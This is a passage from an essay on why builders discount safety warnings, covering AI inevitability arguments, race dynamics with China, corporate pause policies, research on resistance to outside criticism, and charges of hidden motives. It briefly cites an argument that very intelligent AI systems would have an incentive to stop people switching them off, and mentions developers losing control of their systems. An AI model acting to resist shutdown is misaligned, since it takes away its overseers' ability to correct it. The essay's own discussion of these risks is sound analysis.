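Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that companies' terms of use discouraged uninvited researchers from testing AI models, because a researcher who deliberately provoked bad behaviour could lose her account or face legal action. They asked companies to promise not to punish people who did this in good faith.

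Companies have ordinary reasons to limit access. Testing takes engineers' time and can delay a release, and an outsider might leak the model or its secrets. A person who says she is testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison may want to make the poison. These reasons can justify checking who the testers are and what they plan to do, but they are much weaker reasons for ignoring a fault that an uninvited tester has already found.

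Rivals have had more access than the German survey would suggest. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. The exchange doesn't show that either company acted on the findings, but staff who were unwilling to learn from a competitor probably wouldn't have arranged it.

All of this evidence about AI is anecdotal. A few papers and agreements can show that companies sometimes took up outsiders' ideas, but not how much sooner they would have done so if their own staff had thought of them. A citation study could match safety papers from inside and outside the companies by date, topic and whether they included an experiment, then compare how quickly company researchers cited or used them. Researchers who moved between institutions would complicate the comparison. Paul Christiano was at Berkeley when he co-wrote *Concrete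 Problems*, then worked at OpenAI, and then left to found the centre that tested GPT-4.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed to embedding outside evaluators in his company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The experiment with 1,097 employees suggests that this could help, since people may listen more readily to someone they see as part of their own group. But the evaluators may also come to see themselves as part of the group, and grow reluctant to embarrass people they work with every day. Their advice could also seem less valuable once it is always available, as happened with Zoopa's managers. It would help if the evaluators' pay and careers didn't depend on the company, and if they could publish their findings without its permission.

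## Appeals to inevitability and commercial necessity

Even if the battery engineer has read the letter and believes all of it, he can still tell his colleagues, "If we stop selling these, the firm across town will sell worse ones, and we'll be bankrupt by spring."

He may be right about the firm across town, and that is relevant to whether the company should stop. But the campaigner wrote that the pack can catch fire if it charges in the cold, and a competitor's plans don't affect whether that is true.

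In the earlier arithmetic, the chance of a defect was 11%, well above the 5% threshold that justified a pause costing 1 unit. Competition and the threat of bankruptcy can change that threshold. If customers would desert the company during a pause, so that pausing cost 4 units, the threshold would rise to 20% and the engineer would be right to keep selling, but the chance of a defect would still be 11%. An engineer who can't withdraw a pack also has more need than most to know what conditions make it catch fire, since he can still print a warning on the box or tell owners to bring it indoors in winter.

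An appeal to commercial necessity becomes a way of discounting warnings when a builder treats the cost of stopping as a reason to think the danger is small. This is easy to do, because few people like believing both that their product is dangerous and that they have to keep selling it. If a company sells home battery packs that might catch fire, it is likely to estimate its own losses from a pause in sales more carefully than the harm a fire would do to customers. Officials can feel the same pressure on behalf of a whole industry. In 1972, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission argued that banning a type of reactor containment could end nuclear power.

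### The argument at its strongest

People who make the appeal seldom set it out in full. A careful builder could put it like this:

1. Someone will build the technology whatever we do.
2. If we stopped, it would barely change when or how that happens.
3. We are more careful than whoever would take our place.
4. So we should carry on.

Anyone who argues this way has already conceded that the technology is dangerous, since otherwise it wouldn't matter who was careful.

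Suppose an AI developer thinks there is an 8% chance of disaster if it builds a powerful new system, and a 12% chance if a less careful rival builds one instead. If the developer stops, the chance of disaster is 12% multiplied by the chance that the rival builds. Stopping therefore lowers the risk only if the rival's chance of building is below two-thirds, the point at which the risk equals 8%. If the rival's chance is 50%, stopping lowers the risk to 6%. If it is 90%, stopping raises the risk to 10.8%, so the developer should carry on.

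This calculation leaves out the benefits of the technology and assumes that the developer takes the rival's place. But a rival may work faster because the developer is competing. The American atomic bomb project had this effect on the Soviet Union, whose spies at Los Alamos probably saved Soviet scientists a year or more. The table shows how the break-even point changes if the developer's participation speeds up the rival.

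| If the developer carries on | Chance of disaster | Stopping lowers the risk if the rival's chance of building is |
|---|---|---|
| It takes the rival's place | 8% | below 67% |
| It takes the rival's place, but cuts its own testing to stay ahead | 10% | below 83% |
| The rival builds too, and either system could cause a disaster | 19% | anything, even 100% |

The 19% is the chance that at least one of the two systems causes a disaster, if the risks are independent. The developer might answer that its safety research will make the rival's system safer too. If the rival is certain to build, that research would have to cut the rival's risk from 12% to about 4% just to offset the risk the developer adds, which is a lot to expect.

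The developer's withdrawal could also delay the rival's system. If the delay were two years, and other people's safety research cut the system's risk to 7% in that time, stopping would be the safer choice even though the rival was certain to build it.

The developer also supplies the figures for how careful each company is. If the rival is actually just as careful, the break-even point rises to 100%, and stopping helps if there is any chance that the rival won't build. If five developers each believe they are the most careful, at least four of them are wrong.

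### Technologies that people called inevitable

In the 1960s the US government paid Boeing to develop a supersonic airliner. Najeeb Halaby, who ran the Federal Aviation Administration, dismissed objections by saying that such aircraft were coming "as surely as tomorrow" and that people would be flying in them by 1980. According to Invention and Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*, supporters promised as many as 50,000 jobs and pointed out that Britain, France and the Soviet Union were already building their own. Promoters also warned that American airlines would buy the Anglo-French Concorde instead. American Heritage's *Here Comes Superplane* estimates the resulting swing in the balance of trade at about $16 billion. Nixon, in *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, spoke of keeping America's technological leadership, but he also pledged that production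 would not start until the government had dealt with every environmental concern. Congress cut off the money in 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype.

The rivals did build supersonic airliners, and Halaby was right that some people would be flying on them by 1980. But the United States lost very little by not building its own. Only the British and French state airlines exercised their options on Concorde. Just 14 of the aircraft entered commercial service, and the last commercial flight was in 2003.

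Congress had several reasons for stopping the supersonic airliner, including rising costs, doubts about the market and the noise of sonic booms, so this was not simply a case of builders giving way to a safety warning. Some of the warnings also look exaggerated now, since a 1995 analysis estimated that 500 supersonic airliners would thin the ozone layer by 1 to 2%.

Human cloning is closer to a case of a technology being refused on principle. After Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning people, and other governments took similar steps. Karpf's *the myth of technological inevitability* reviews the magazine *WIRED*'s coverage of the subject between 1997 and 2002. Richard Seed, a physicist who had announced that he would clone a human before anyone could ban it, wrote in 1998, "If I don't do it, someone else will." A February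 2001 cover story predicted a human clone within 12 months. One company president thought it had probably happened already because it was "too bloody easy".

Nobody has shown that a human has ever been cloned. Karpf argues that this is because research needs laboratories, money and colleagues, and a team who cloned a child in secret would have had to deceive their university and risk their careers. Cloning is also biologically difficult, and Dolly took 277 attempts, but that can't be the whole obstacle, because scientists in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018. A cloned baby would give no country an advantage over its enemies and few companies a profit, so human cloning was easy to give up.

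The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, by the research group AI Impacts, collects technologies that someone could have expected to gain from but passed up because of harm to other people. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, also from AI Impacts, describes one of the project's candidates, the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These trials could speed up vaccine research, but regulators have nearly put an end to them.

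*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, gives a longer list of abandoned weapons. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust". Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never carried out. Maas thinks people underestimate how often states abandon weapons because the weapons that were built are much better known.

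Many technologies went ahead despite fierce opposition. Croppers smashed shearing frames, but the frames still spread through Yorkshire because any mill owner who bought one could undercut a neighbour who didn't. Most countries that considered nuclear weapons did without them, but nine have them. Someone will probably build a technology if it is profitable at every stage of development, if rivals can copy it cheaply, or if a state thinks its survival depends on it.

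Maas says that restraint was easier when a technology yielded no profitable products during its development and a single institution controlled it. AI developers have both customers and competitors, so by this account AI is harder to restrain than cloning. But only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, and they buy their chips from a small number of suppliers. A government could monitor them more easily than it could have monitored every mill in Yorkshire.

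A builder who says that nobody can halt a technology also hasn't explained why nobody could license it. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes that American companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight, and that every state examines hairdressers before it licenses them. The hairdressing example is weak evidence, because countries don't worry about falling behind one another in that trade.

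### If someone else would take the job

The second premise, that stopping would barely change anything, already worried philosophers in the 1970s. In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, Glover (1975) discussed a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. He agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but correctly points out that another applicant will do it if he refuses.

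Glover judges actions mainly by their consequences, so he can't just reply that the work is wrong whatever happens. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College course notes on the essay, he holds that an action that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. But he thinks people often mistake a small difference for none.

Glover's best-known example is about bandits. A hundred armed men raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each steals one plate of beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each man takes a single bean from every plate instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, and each bandit goes home with a full lunch and a clear conscience, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his share of the harm, even though nobody could detect any single theft. He calls this the *principle of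 divisibility*.

If five AI developers each bring a dangerous system forward by two months, each could say that two months hardly matter, but together they have taken ten months from the people trying to make the system safe. By Glover's principle, each developer is responsible for two of those months.

Glover asks what else changes when the scientist refuses. He could do useful research that the person who takes the job might never have done. His refusal might make weapons work a little less respectable among his colleagues, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job and secretly worked slowly, years of pretending might make him less honest in the rest of his life. Glover calls effects that feed on themselves *spirals*, such as when a currency falls and people sell it because they see others selling.

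Glover admits that an unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects might still be right to take the job. A small firm that sells a chatbot built on another company's model may be in a similar position, because competitors would quickly take over its customers. This is much harder to believe of a frontier AI developer, which employs some of the few people able to do the work. If such a developer stopped and explained why, governments would notice.

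Glover is equally wary of people who refuse to take part just to keep their own hands clean. He calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after a passage in which the novelist says in his Nobel lecture that lies may rule the world, but not with his help. Glover thinks this attitude can be self-indulgent, because the refusal may harm other people. A developer who really would make the outcome safer by staying in the race shouldn't quit just to avoid blame.

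### How a belief in inevitability makes itself true

Two developers might both follow the two-thirds rule, each stopping if it thinks the other is less than two-thirds likely to build. If each puts the other's chance at 90%, both build, and both will say afterwards that they were right. If each puts it at 50%, both stop, even though the technology and its danger are the same as in the first case.

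Other people can help make the prediction come true. An investor puts money into an AI company because he thinks AI is coming anyway, a graduate takes a job there for the same reason, and a legislator doesn't draft a law that he thinks would be futile. A false belief can also hold a technology back in the same way. According to Maas, nobody in England pursued mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly thought Parliament had outlawed them.

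Calling a technology inevitable can also change what people argue about. Karpf says it shifts the question from whether to build something to when. An opinion column in ITWeb likewise complains that once people present AI as unstoppable, anyone who asks about evidence or cost sounds like an enemy of progress. Both claims are plausible, but neither writer measured how many people change their minds. *WIRED* told its readers for five years that human cloning was inevitable, but its predictions did not lead to a human clone. A belief in inevitability probably has the most effect when the technology already has financial and legal support.

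### The case from competition with China

In the United States, the most common appeal to necessity is now about China. At Davos in January 2026, Sacks, who was still Trump's adviser, said that a "fit of pessimism" could make the country lose the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). He was particularly worried about the states passing 1,200 AI laws.

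In September, after Amodei called on companies and governments to slow down, Trump refused. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would let China get ahead.

This is a serious argument, because a state with much better AI than its enemies might be able to shut down their power grids or design weapons they couldn't defend against. If one state gained that ability, later caution by others might not help. The West's lead may also be small. Bove notes that some Chinese models match or beat Western ones at particular kinds of reasoning. An agreement would also be difficult to police. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like any other from above, so each side would suspect the other of cheating.

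If the earlier calculation also counts domination by a hostile state as a disaster, the chance of disaster when the rival builds might be 20% instead of 12%. Stopping unilaterally then lowers the risk only if the rival's chance of building is below 40%. On these figures, someone who thinks China is very likely to build should oppose a unilateral halt, and can do so without discounting any warning about AI.

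But Amodei's proposal included China. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he wanted democratic governments to agree on safety standards and to negotiate with "authoritarian powers" such as China. The objection that "China will build it" therefore answers him only if China would refuse to slow down or would cheat, and it might do either. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, told Common Dreams that China is also worried about the danger and that it is too early to give up on a deal. It is hard to know who is right without trying to negotiate one.

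The argument also works better against some dangers than others. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports Trump's claim that winning would itself help with the risks. Winning would help with the risk that China uses AI against America, but it would do little to stop American developers from losing control of their own system, which may be more likely if they skip tests in order to win. Sacks has a point about 1,200 conflicting laws, but a single law requiring companies to report accidents would hardly slow them.

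Fear of a rival can also outlast the evidence for it. Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they thought Germany might build one first. Late in 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up, and he left. Almost all his colleagues stayed. Their fear had been reasonable when they joined, but they no longer had that reason to continue. (The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, so a later version of the fear came true.)

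Sacks answered the AI companies in September by telling them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. Johnson also wanted the companies to take the lead on safety. The companies usually say that none of them can pause alone, and Max Tegmark, an organiser of the pause letter, thinks this is why no laboratory paused in 2023. The companies continue training while saying that they need politicians to act.

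### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published broadly similar safety policies. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

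The break-even example gives the best defence of this change. A developer with a long lead can pause for six months and still be ahead, so its pause delays the danger. In a close race, a less careful rival may take the lead during the pause. It is also more honest to withdraw a promise than to keep it in writing and break it later. Anthropic did not deny the danger, so by the definitions used here it changed its conduct without discounting a warning.

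Developers are most tempted to cut their testing when the race is close, which is when the new policy no longer requires a pause. If every developer adopted the same condition, only a leader that was well ahead could ever have to stop. Sacks had observed in August 2025 that no leading model was far ahead of the others. As in Glover's spirals, if the first policy encouraged other companies to make promises, the weaker one may encourage them to weaken theirs, although nobody has shown that either effect was large.

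A company that won't stop alone can still try to get its rivals to stop with it, as Amodei did in September. Altman responded that he would put off selling OpenAI's shares to the public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, WYSO reports. His response suggests that commercial pressure leaves companies more freedom to act than they often claim, although postponing a share sale is much easier than halting research.

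### An insider's challenge to inevitability

In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that it was "lazy" to think that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to make it safe, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. The next day he added that "this path is not inevitable", in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

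His first post also said that superintelligence "is arriving", which sounds like the view he was criticising. The two statements are compatible if he meant that very capable systems are coming but people can still choose what to use them for. He mentioned a call by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, for all laboratories to spend most of their computing power on serving customers instead of on AI that improves itself. That proposal concerns the direction of the technology, and people can support it without believing in a complete halt.

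It is hard to accuse Wang of not understanding the industry. But *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*, in The Free Press Journal, points out that he blamed the industry's "default path" without saying whether Meta was on it. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, agreed with most of Wang's post but noticed that Wang never said Meta would slow down or stop. Wang said Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, so the company can evidently hold a product back. He would have made a stronger case by naming a test result that would make Meta stop training a model even if OpenAI continued.

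## Who delivers the warning, and the charge of hidden motives

Alexandr Wang could call his own industry's thinking lazy because he runs AI at Meta. The AI laboratories would probably have been less receptive to a sociologist who posted the same words. Psychologists have tested guesses like this for more than twenty years by showing people the same criticism and changing only who makes it.

### The same words from a stranger

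Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002), in *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, had Australians read scripts in which a speaker, identified as either Australian or foreign, praised or criticized Australia. Readers tolerated criticism from the Australian surprisingly well but were defensive about criticism from the foreigner. Students reacted the same way to criticism of university students. The researchers called this the *intergroup sensitivity effect*. A further experiment suggested that it arises because people see criticism from a fellow group member as more legitimate and constructive.

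People seem to doubt an outsider's motives more than her knowledge. Hornsey found that foreign critics who had lived and worked in Australia for several years met just as much defensiveness as those who had never visited (University of Queensland, 2004). *A Further Examination of the Intergroup Sensitivity Effect* (Tan, 2016) describes work by Hornsey and Imani in which people were readier to believe that a fellow member wanted to improve the group than that an outsider did, and this belief helped to explain why they were more defensive towards outsiders. So an engineer may tell a campaigner that she doesn't understand batteries when he is really bothered that she seems to wish his company harm. In that case, having a chemistry degree won't make him more willing to read her letter.

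Thürmer and McCrea (2021) say in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect* that most of the early studies were too small and recorded only what people said. They registered their own plan in advance and also measured behaviour. They expected that only people who belonged to the criticized group and cared about it would make sacrifices to punish an outside critic. But the effect was even larger among bystanders, who belonged to neither the critic's group nor the criticized one. (This appears to be the first of two large registered experiments, with 1,459 and 828 participants, listed in a conference abstract by Thürmer and McCrea.) People may therefore be following a general rule against criticizing other people's groups. If the rule extends to companies, a campaigner who criticizes a battery maker may also irritate customers and journalists who have no stake in it.

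A later test gives a better estimate of the effect's size. Thürmer, McCrea and Beck (2025), in *Message source effects on rejection and costly punishment of criticism across cultures*, showed 2,207 people in Canada, China and Japan comments describing the people of some country as difficult to work with. A computer randomly chose whether each comment came from that country or from abroad. Participants could withhold lottery tickets from the commenter, but lost one of their own for every two they withheld. The table shows the difference a foreign source made, in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers vary.

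| Reaction to a foreign critic | Own country criticized | Another country criticized |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the comment less constructive | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Finds it more threatening | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Thinks less of the commenter | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Feels angrier | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Awards fewer tickets | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Psychologists would call most of these effects small. The effects also differed by country, which the averages don't show. Canadian and Japanese participants generally reacted more strongly on behalf of other countries than their own, as in the 2021 study. Chinese participants reacted more strongly on behalf of their own country and did not clearly withhold tickets over criticism of anyone else.

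In five experiments with 656 people, Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre found that group members prioritized arguing with an outside critic over finishing their own work, even when they had an incentive to finish it (*Motivated Collective Defensiveness*).

### Criticism at work

Liang, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *The intergroup sensitivity effect in mergers and acquisitions*, set the experiment in an imaginary company. They asked 452 people to picture themselves at a firm that had just bought a smaller one, where a colleague called Alex complained over coffee about the firm's culture and leadership. People rated how insulting, irritating and so on the complaint was on a five-point scale. The average was 2.71 if Alex came from their own firm and 3.49 if Alex came from the other, a gap of 0.71 standard deviations. The gap was slightly wider, at 0.78 standard deviations, when people rated whether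 Alex was well informed, qualified and entitled to comment. A second experiment, with 587 people, found the effect again.

Some of this looks sensible, since a newcomer from the other firm would know less about the place. Part of the gap may also come from the pronoun, because the insider said "our workplace" and the outsider said "your workplace". Liang and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment that found no clear effect. They left it out because many participants misunderstood the scenario.

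The pronoun may well matter, because Tan reports that outsiders get a better hearing when they say "we" or admit that their own group has the same problem. Liang and colleagues report that it also helps to praise something else about the group and to be concrete (people take "Italians talk loudly" better than "Italians are noisy"). Members can lose their advantage if they are new to the group or seem uncommitted to it. However, Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor (2013), in *Shooting the messenger*, found that people rejected outside critics whether their arguments were good or bad. That is discouraging for a campaigner with eleven test results, although an engineer can check those results in a way that nobody can check a remark about Italians.

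A critic may do better if she criticizes the engineer's work and not his character. Rösler, van Nunspeet and Ellemers (2021), in *Don't tell me about my moral failures but motivate me to improve*, ran two studies, the first with 196 people, in which participants recalled criticism from their workplace. Participants said that criticism of their competence motivated them to improve more than criticism of their honesty did, and more often led them to change what they did, regardless of who had criticized them. Competence may be easier to fix than honesty, and memories of past criticism are unreliable, but "your pack fails at minus ten" still seems a better opening than "you are gambling with children's lives".

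These studies cover insults to a country, complaints about an office and remarks to an individual. No similar study appears to have tested how engineers respond when a colleague or a stranger tells them their product is dangerous. The closest evidence is probably Keil and colleagues' work on computing projects, in which people took a risk warning more seriously from a partner than from an opponent.

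### What AI researchers would rather read

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed several introductions to the dangers of advanced AI to 28 researchers, recruited from randomly selected authors at the main machine-learning conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked each one, agreed with it and found it informative. Their favourite was a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley. They were least keen on essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, which people already worried about AI tend to admire. Several said they wanted to hear from AI researchers, with more evidence and less philosophy.

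This looks like the intergroup sensitivity effect, but the pilot can't show that. Hornsey's team kept the criticism the same and changed the speaker, whereas the pilot's texts differed in author, style and content. Steinhardt belongs to the field and writes in its style. His posts also barely mention alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and don't explicitly claim that AI could wipe us out. The researchers may have trusted a colleague, enjoyed the technical style, or been relieved that he didn't ask them to believe much.

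The rest of the ranking doesn't fit a simple preference for insiders. A talk by Gates, who was not an AI researcher and spoke entirely about alignment and existential risk, came in the group just behind Steinhardt. It did better than a piece by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. The respondents knew that Gates was running the survey, which may have made them kinder. There were also only 28 respondents, so a few harsh readers could have changed the order. A better test would be to give researchers the same text under different bylines and measure whether it changed their minds as well as whether they liked it.

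Earlier that year Gates had interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to the same kind of conference. Gates asked what they thought of two arguments: that very intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that they would have an incentive to stop people switching them off. The researchers were fairly evenly split on both. Five or six months later, 51% of those followed up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

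This is a much better result than Field got from short texts, which had little effect on anyone. A long private conversation lets people raise an objection and hear the answer. However, Gates had no comparison group, the researchers were judging the effect on themselves, and a lasting effect on their beliefs may not mean they became more worried. They had also agreed to the conversation, unlike the engineer who received the letter.

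### Interest as evidence

A builder's suspicion of an outsider's motives is often just a feeling, but the builder can also use it as an argument against the warning, called the motive charge. The outsider may have something to gain, and that may matter.

Suppose the engineer learns that the campaigner owns shares in a company that makes fireproof sheds. If there is an even chance that the shares would have made her warn whatever she found, the earlier warning rates of 60% for defective designs and 10% for sound ones become 80% and 55%. The likelihood ratio falls from 6 to about 1.5, so her warning raises the chance of a defect only from 2% to about 3%, and the engineer can keep selling. But if there is only a one-in-ten chance that the shares would have made her warn regardless, the ratio is still about 3.4 and the chance of a defect is about 6.4%, which is above the 5% at which he should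 pause.

So it isn't enough to show that a critic has a motive. The engineer also needs some idea of how likely she was to warn without it. (Her test results, as before, are separate evidence.)

The engineer's assurances should be judged the same way. Because recalls are expensive, his company might call 99% of its sound packs safe and also 90% of its defective ones. The company's assurance that a pack is safe would then lower the chance of a defect only from 2% to 1.8%. Anyone who dismisses the campaigner because of her shares should be at least as skeptical of an engineer whose entire income depends on the pack.

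### Bootleggers and subpoenas

Marc Andreessen made a well-known version of the motive charge in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought alcohol was wicked, and bootleggers gained from it because it shut down their legal competitors. In Andreessen's analogy, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, while the bootleggers are executives who would make more money if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source rivals. He added that anyone who receives a salary or grants to spread panic about AI is probably a bootlegger too.

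This is a good reason to read a proposed law carefully. If a licence costs so much that only four companies can afford one, their support is weak evidence that the law would improve public safety. But a law can benefit the bootleggers and still be a good idea. Andreessen's scheme also makes every critic either naive or self-interested, with no place for one who is sincere and correct. He did answer five feared dangers one by one, arguing for example that AI is not alive and so has no wish to kill anybody. The strength of that argument doesn't depend on the critics' motives. Andreessen has a financial interest too, since his firm invests in the start-ups that such regulation might keep out.

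OpenAI went further in 2025 and used the courts to look for its critics' motives. It was in a legal fight with Elon Musk, a co-founder who had become a competitor, over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. During the case, it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode, The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI said some of these groups had opposed the restructuring alongside Musk, and it wanted to know who was funding them and whether he was involved. Encode and The Midas Project denied that Musk funded them. He had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said OpenAI also demanded private messages about a California bill on AI safety.

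It was fair to ask whether Musk was funding the groups. If one rival had secretly paid for all seven, their complaints would have been closer to one complaint than to seven independent ones. But the answer could not have shown whether the restructuring was a good idea, and the groups' messages about a state bill seem to have little to do with a dispute with Musk. Unlike David Sacks's complaint about rich donors, such a demand also means a small charity has to find and pay a lawyer, so it can discourage critics even if it turns up nothing.

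### Jensen Huang's explanations

Builders also accuse one another of hidden motives. In May 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that some chief executives who warned of an AI apocalypse had a "God complex" (Ma, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*, 2026). In September he told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking about cybersecurity so much because the industry was about to launch products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked (Axios, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026).

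Later that month he told CBS that the warnings made no sense to him, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He said he didn't know what those reasons were, but *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) also quotes him as suggesting that AI leaders wanted relief from existing laws.

Over about five months, Huang attributed the warnings to vanity, sales and a wish to escape the law. Different executives may well have different motives. But in the CBS interview he went from finding the warnings senseless to suspecting a hidden motive, without considering that either he or the people giving them might have made an honest mistake.

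He also called concerns about AI safety legitimate, and argued that companies should put engineers to work on it and answer to existing law before legislators write new rules. Readers can check his suggestion about legal relief against what the executives proposed. A proposal for a national law that cancelled stricter state laws would fit it, but a proposal to require companies to let in outside evaluators would not.

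Huang put the chance that the world ends by 2030 at 0%. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence could change that figure, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero. He presumably meant only that it was very unlikely, which is reasonable for a date so close.

Axios notes that Huang can sell more chips if AI grows and governments restrict it less. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was "talking his own book" but also a genuine techno-optimist. The people Huang accuses could be just as sincere and just as self-interested.

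### When outsiders call the warnings marketing

Some of the harshest critics of the laboratories' warnings work outside the industry. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls such warnings "doom trolling". He was responding to a report that Anthropic published in June 2026 about AI systems that improve themselves. He asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

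A developer could also sincerely believe that a more careless rival would take its place, even if that belief is wrong or self-serving. Anthropic's motives don't change how dangerous a self-improving system would be. Newport says, as a computer scientist, that companies can build very useful products without risking catastrophe. He may be right, but that doesn't tell us whether these companies are doing so.

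In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) raises the possibility that the warnings are hype to attract investors, but her main argument doesn't depend on it. She says talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid questions about data centres and AI in war, whatever the executives believe. Her complaint is about where public attention goes, and she could be right even if the extinction risk is real.

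How much a builder's warning should count depends on how it affects the builder's business. Suppose the head of the battery company announces that the pack may be dangerous. If the announcement would cost him a fortune, he might make it for 20% of defective packs and 1% of sound ones. That is a likelihood ratio of 20, which raises the chance of a defect from 2% to 29%. If the announcement would increase sales, he might make it for 20% of defective packs and 15% of sound ones, and the chance would rise only to about 2.6%.

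For AI companies, the evidence of a hidden motive is mixed. A model that sounds frightening also sounds powerful, which may impress investors and customers, and a company that sells protection against hackers gains if people fear them. But Lennard herself notes that AI stocks had fallen during the latest round of warnings, and Altman put off OpenAI's share sale. A company using warnings as marketing would be unlikely to want either.

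### Nobody left to listen to

A builder can dismiss an academic's warning about AI because she has never trained a frontier model. An executive who gives the same warning has that experience, but others can say he is selling something. Critics can point to a charity researcher's donors, or say that a former employee may have a grudge or a book to promote. Each objection may be fair to the person it is about, and different people usually make them. But someone who accepts all of them has no one left to believe, and has in effect decided before hearing any warning that it won't count as evidence.

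The engineer could avoid this by saying in advance whose warning he would take seriously, such as that of a retired battery designer who owns no shares. The campaigner could then find one. If he can't think of anybody, her motives are not the reason he rejects the warning.

Jacob Coxon comes fairly close to meeting both objections. He worked on AI at Anthropic until September 2026, when he resigned and warned that AI could soon destroy humanity. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, which counts against a financial motive. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He is a good witness to what his colleagues believed, since he worked beside them, but his resignation is much weaker evidence that they were right than whatever persuaded them.

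## The Atomic Energy Commission and its reactor-safety and radiation critics

In 1969 two scientists at a laboratory funded by the US Atomic Energy Commission attacked the Commission's radiation limits and stayed in their jobs, whereas Jacob Coxon gave his warning about AI as he left Anthropic.

The Commission had a conflict of interest written into law. Congress created it in 1946 mainly to make nuclear weapons, and in 1954 told it both to promote nuclear power and to regulate it. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, describes an agency that subsidised and advertised the nuclear industry while also inspecting it. The Commission's chairman, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, co-wrote a book in 1971 predicting that nuclear power would soon be cheap enough to transform poor countries. (Walker was the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the regulating in 1975. He says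 that it left him free to reach his own conclusions.)

### Fallout and infant deaths

Ernest Sternglass, a radiation physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, claimed that fallout from nuclear tests had killed 375,000 American babies between 1951 and 1966. The infant death rate had fallen quickly from 1935 to 1950 and more slowly afterwards. Sternglass extended the earlier trend past 1950 and blamed fallout for every death above it. In 1969 *Esquire* published his argument as "The Death of All Children" and took out full-page newspaper advertisements for it.

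The Commission's scientists responded to the claim by saying that sulpha drugs and antibiotics had made the earlier decline unusually fast, so there was no reason to expect it to continue. John Storer, of the Commission's biology division, pointed out that young men's hair had been getting longer at about the same rate as the use of communications satellites had grown.

People with no reason to protect the Commission also disputed Sternglass's estimate of 375,000 infant deaths. Patricia Lindop and Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the atomic bomb project, extended his trend line backwards and found that it implied every American baby would have died less than a century earlier. Sternglass had also relied on a Swedish scientist's experiments with mice, but the scientist replied that his mice had received at least 1,000 times the dose a person could get after a nuclear test. The physicist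 Freeman Dyson thought Sternglass might still be right. That possibility was a good argument for more research, but it did not support the estimate.

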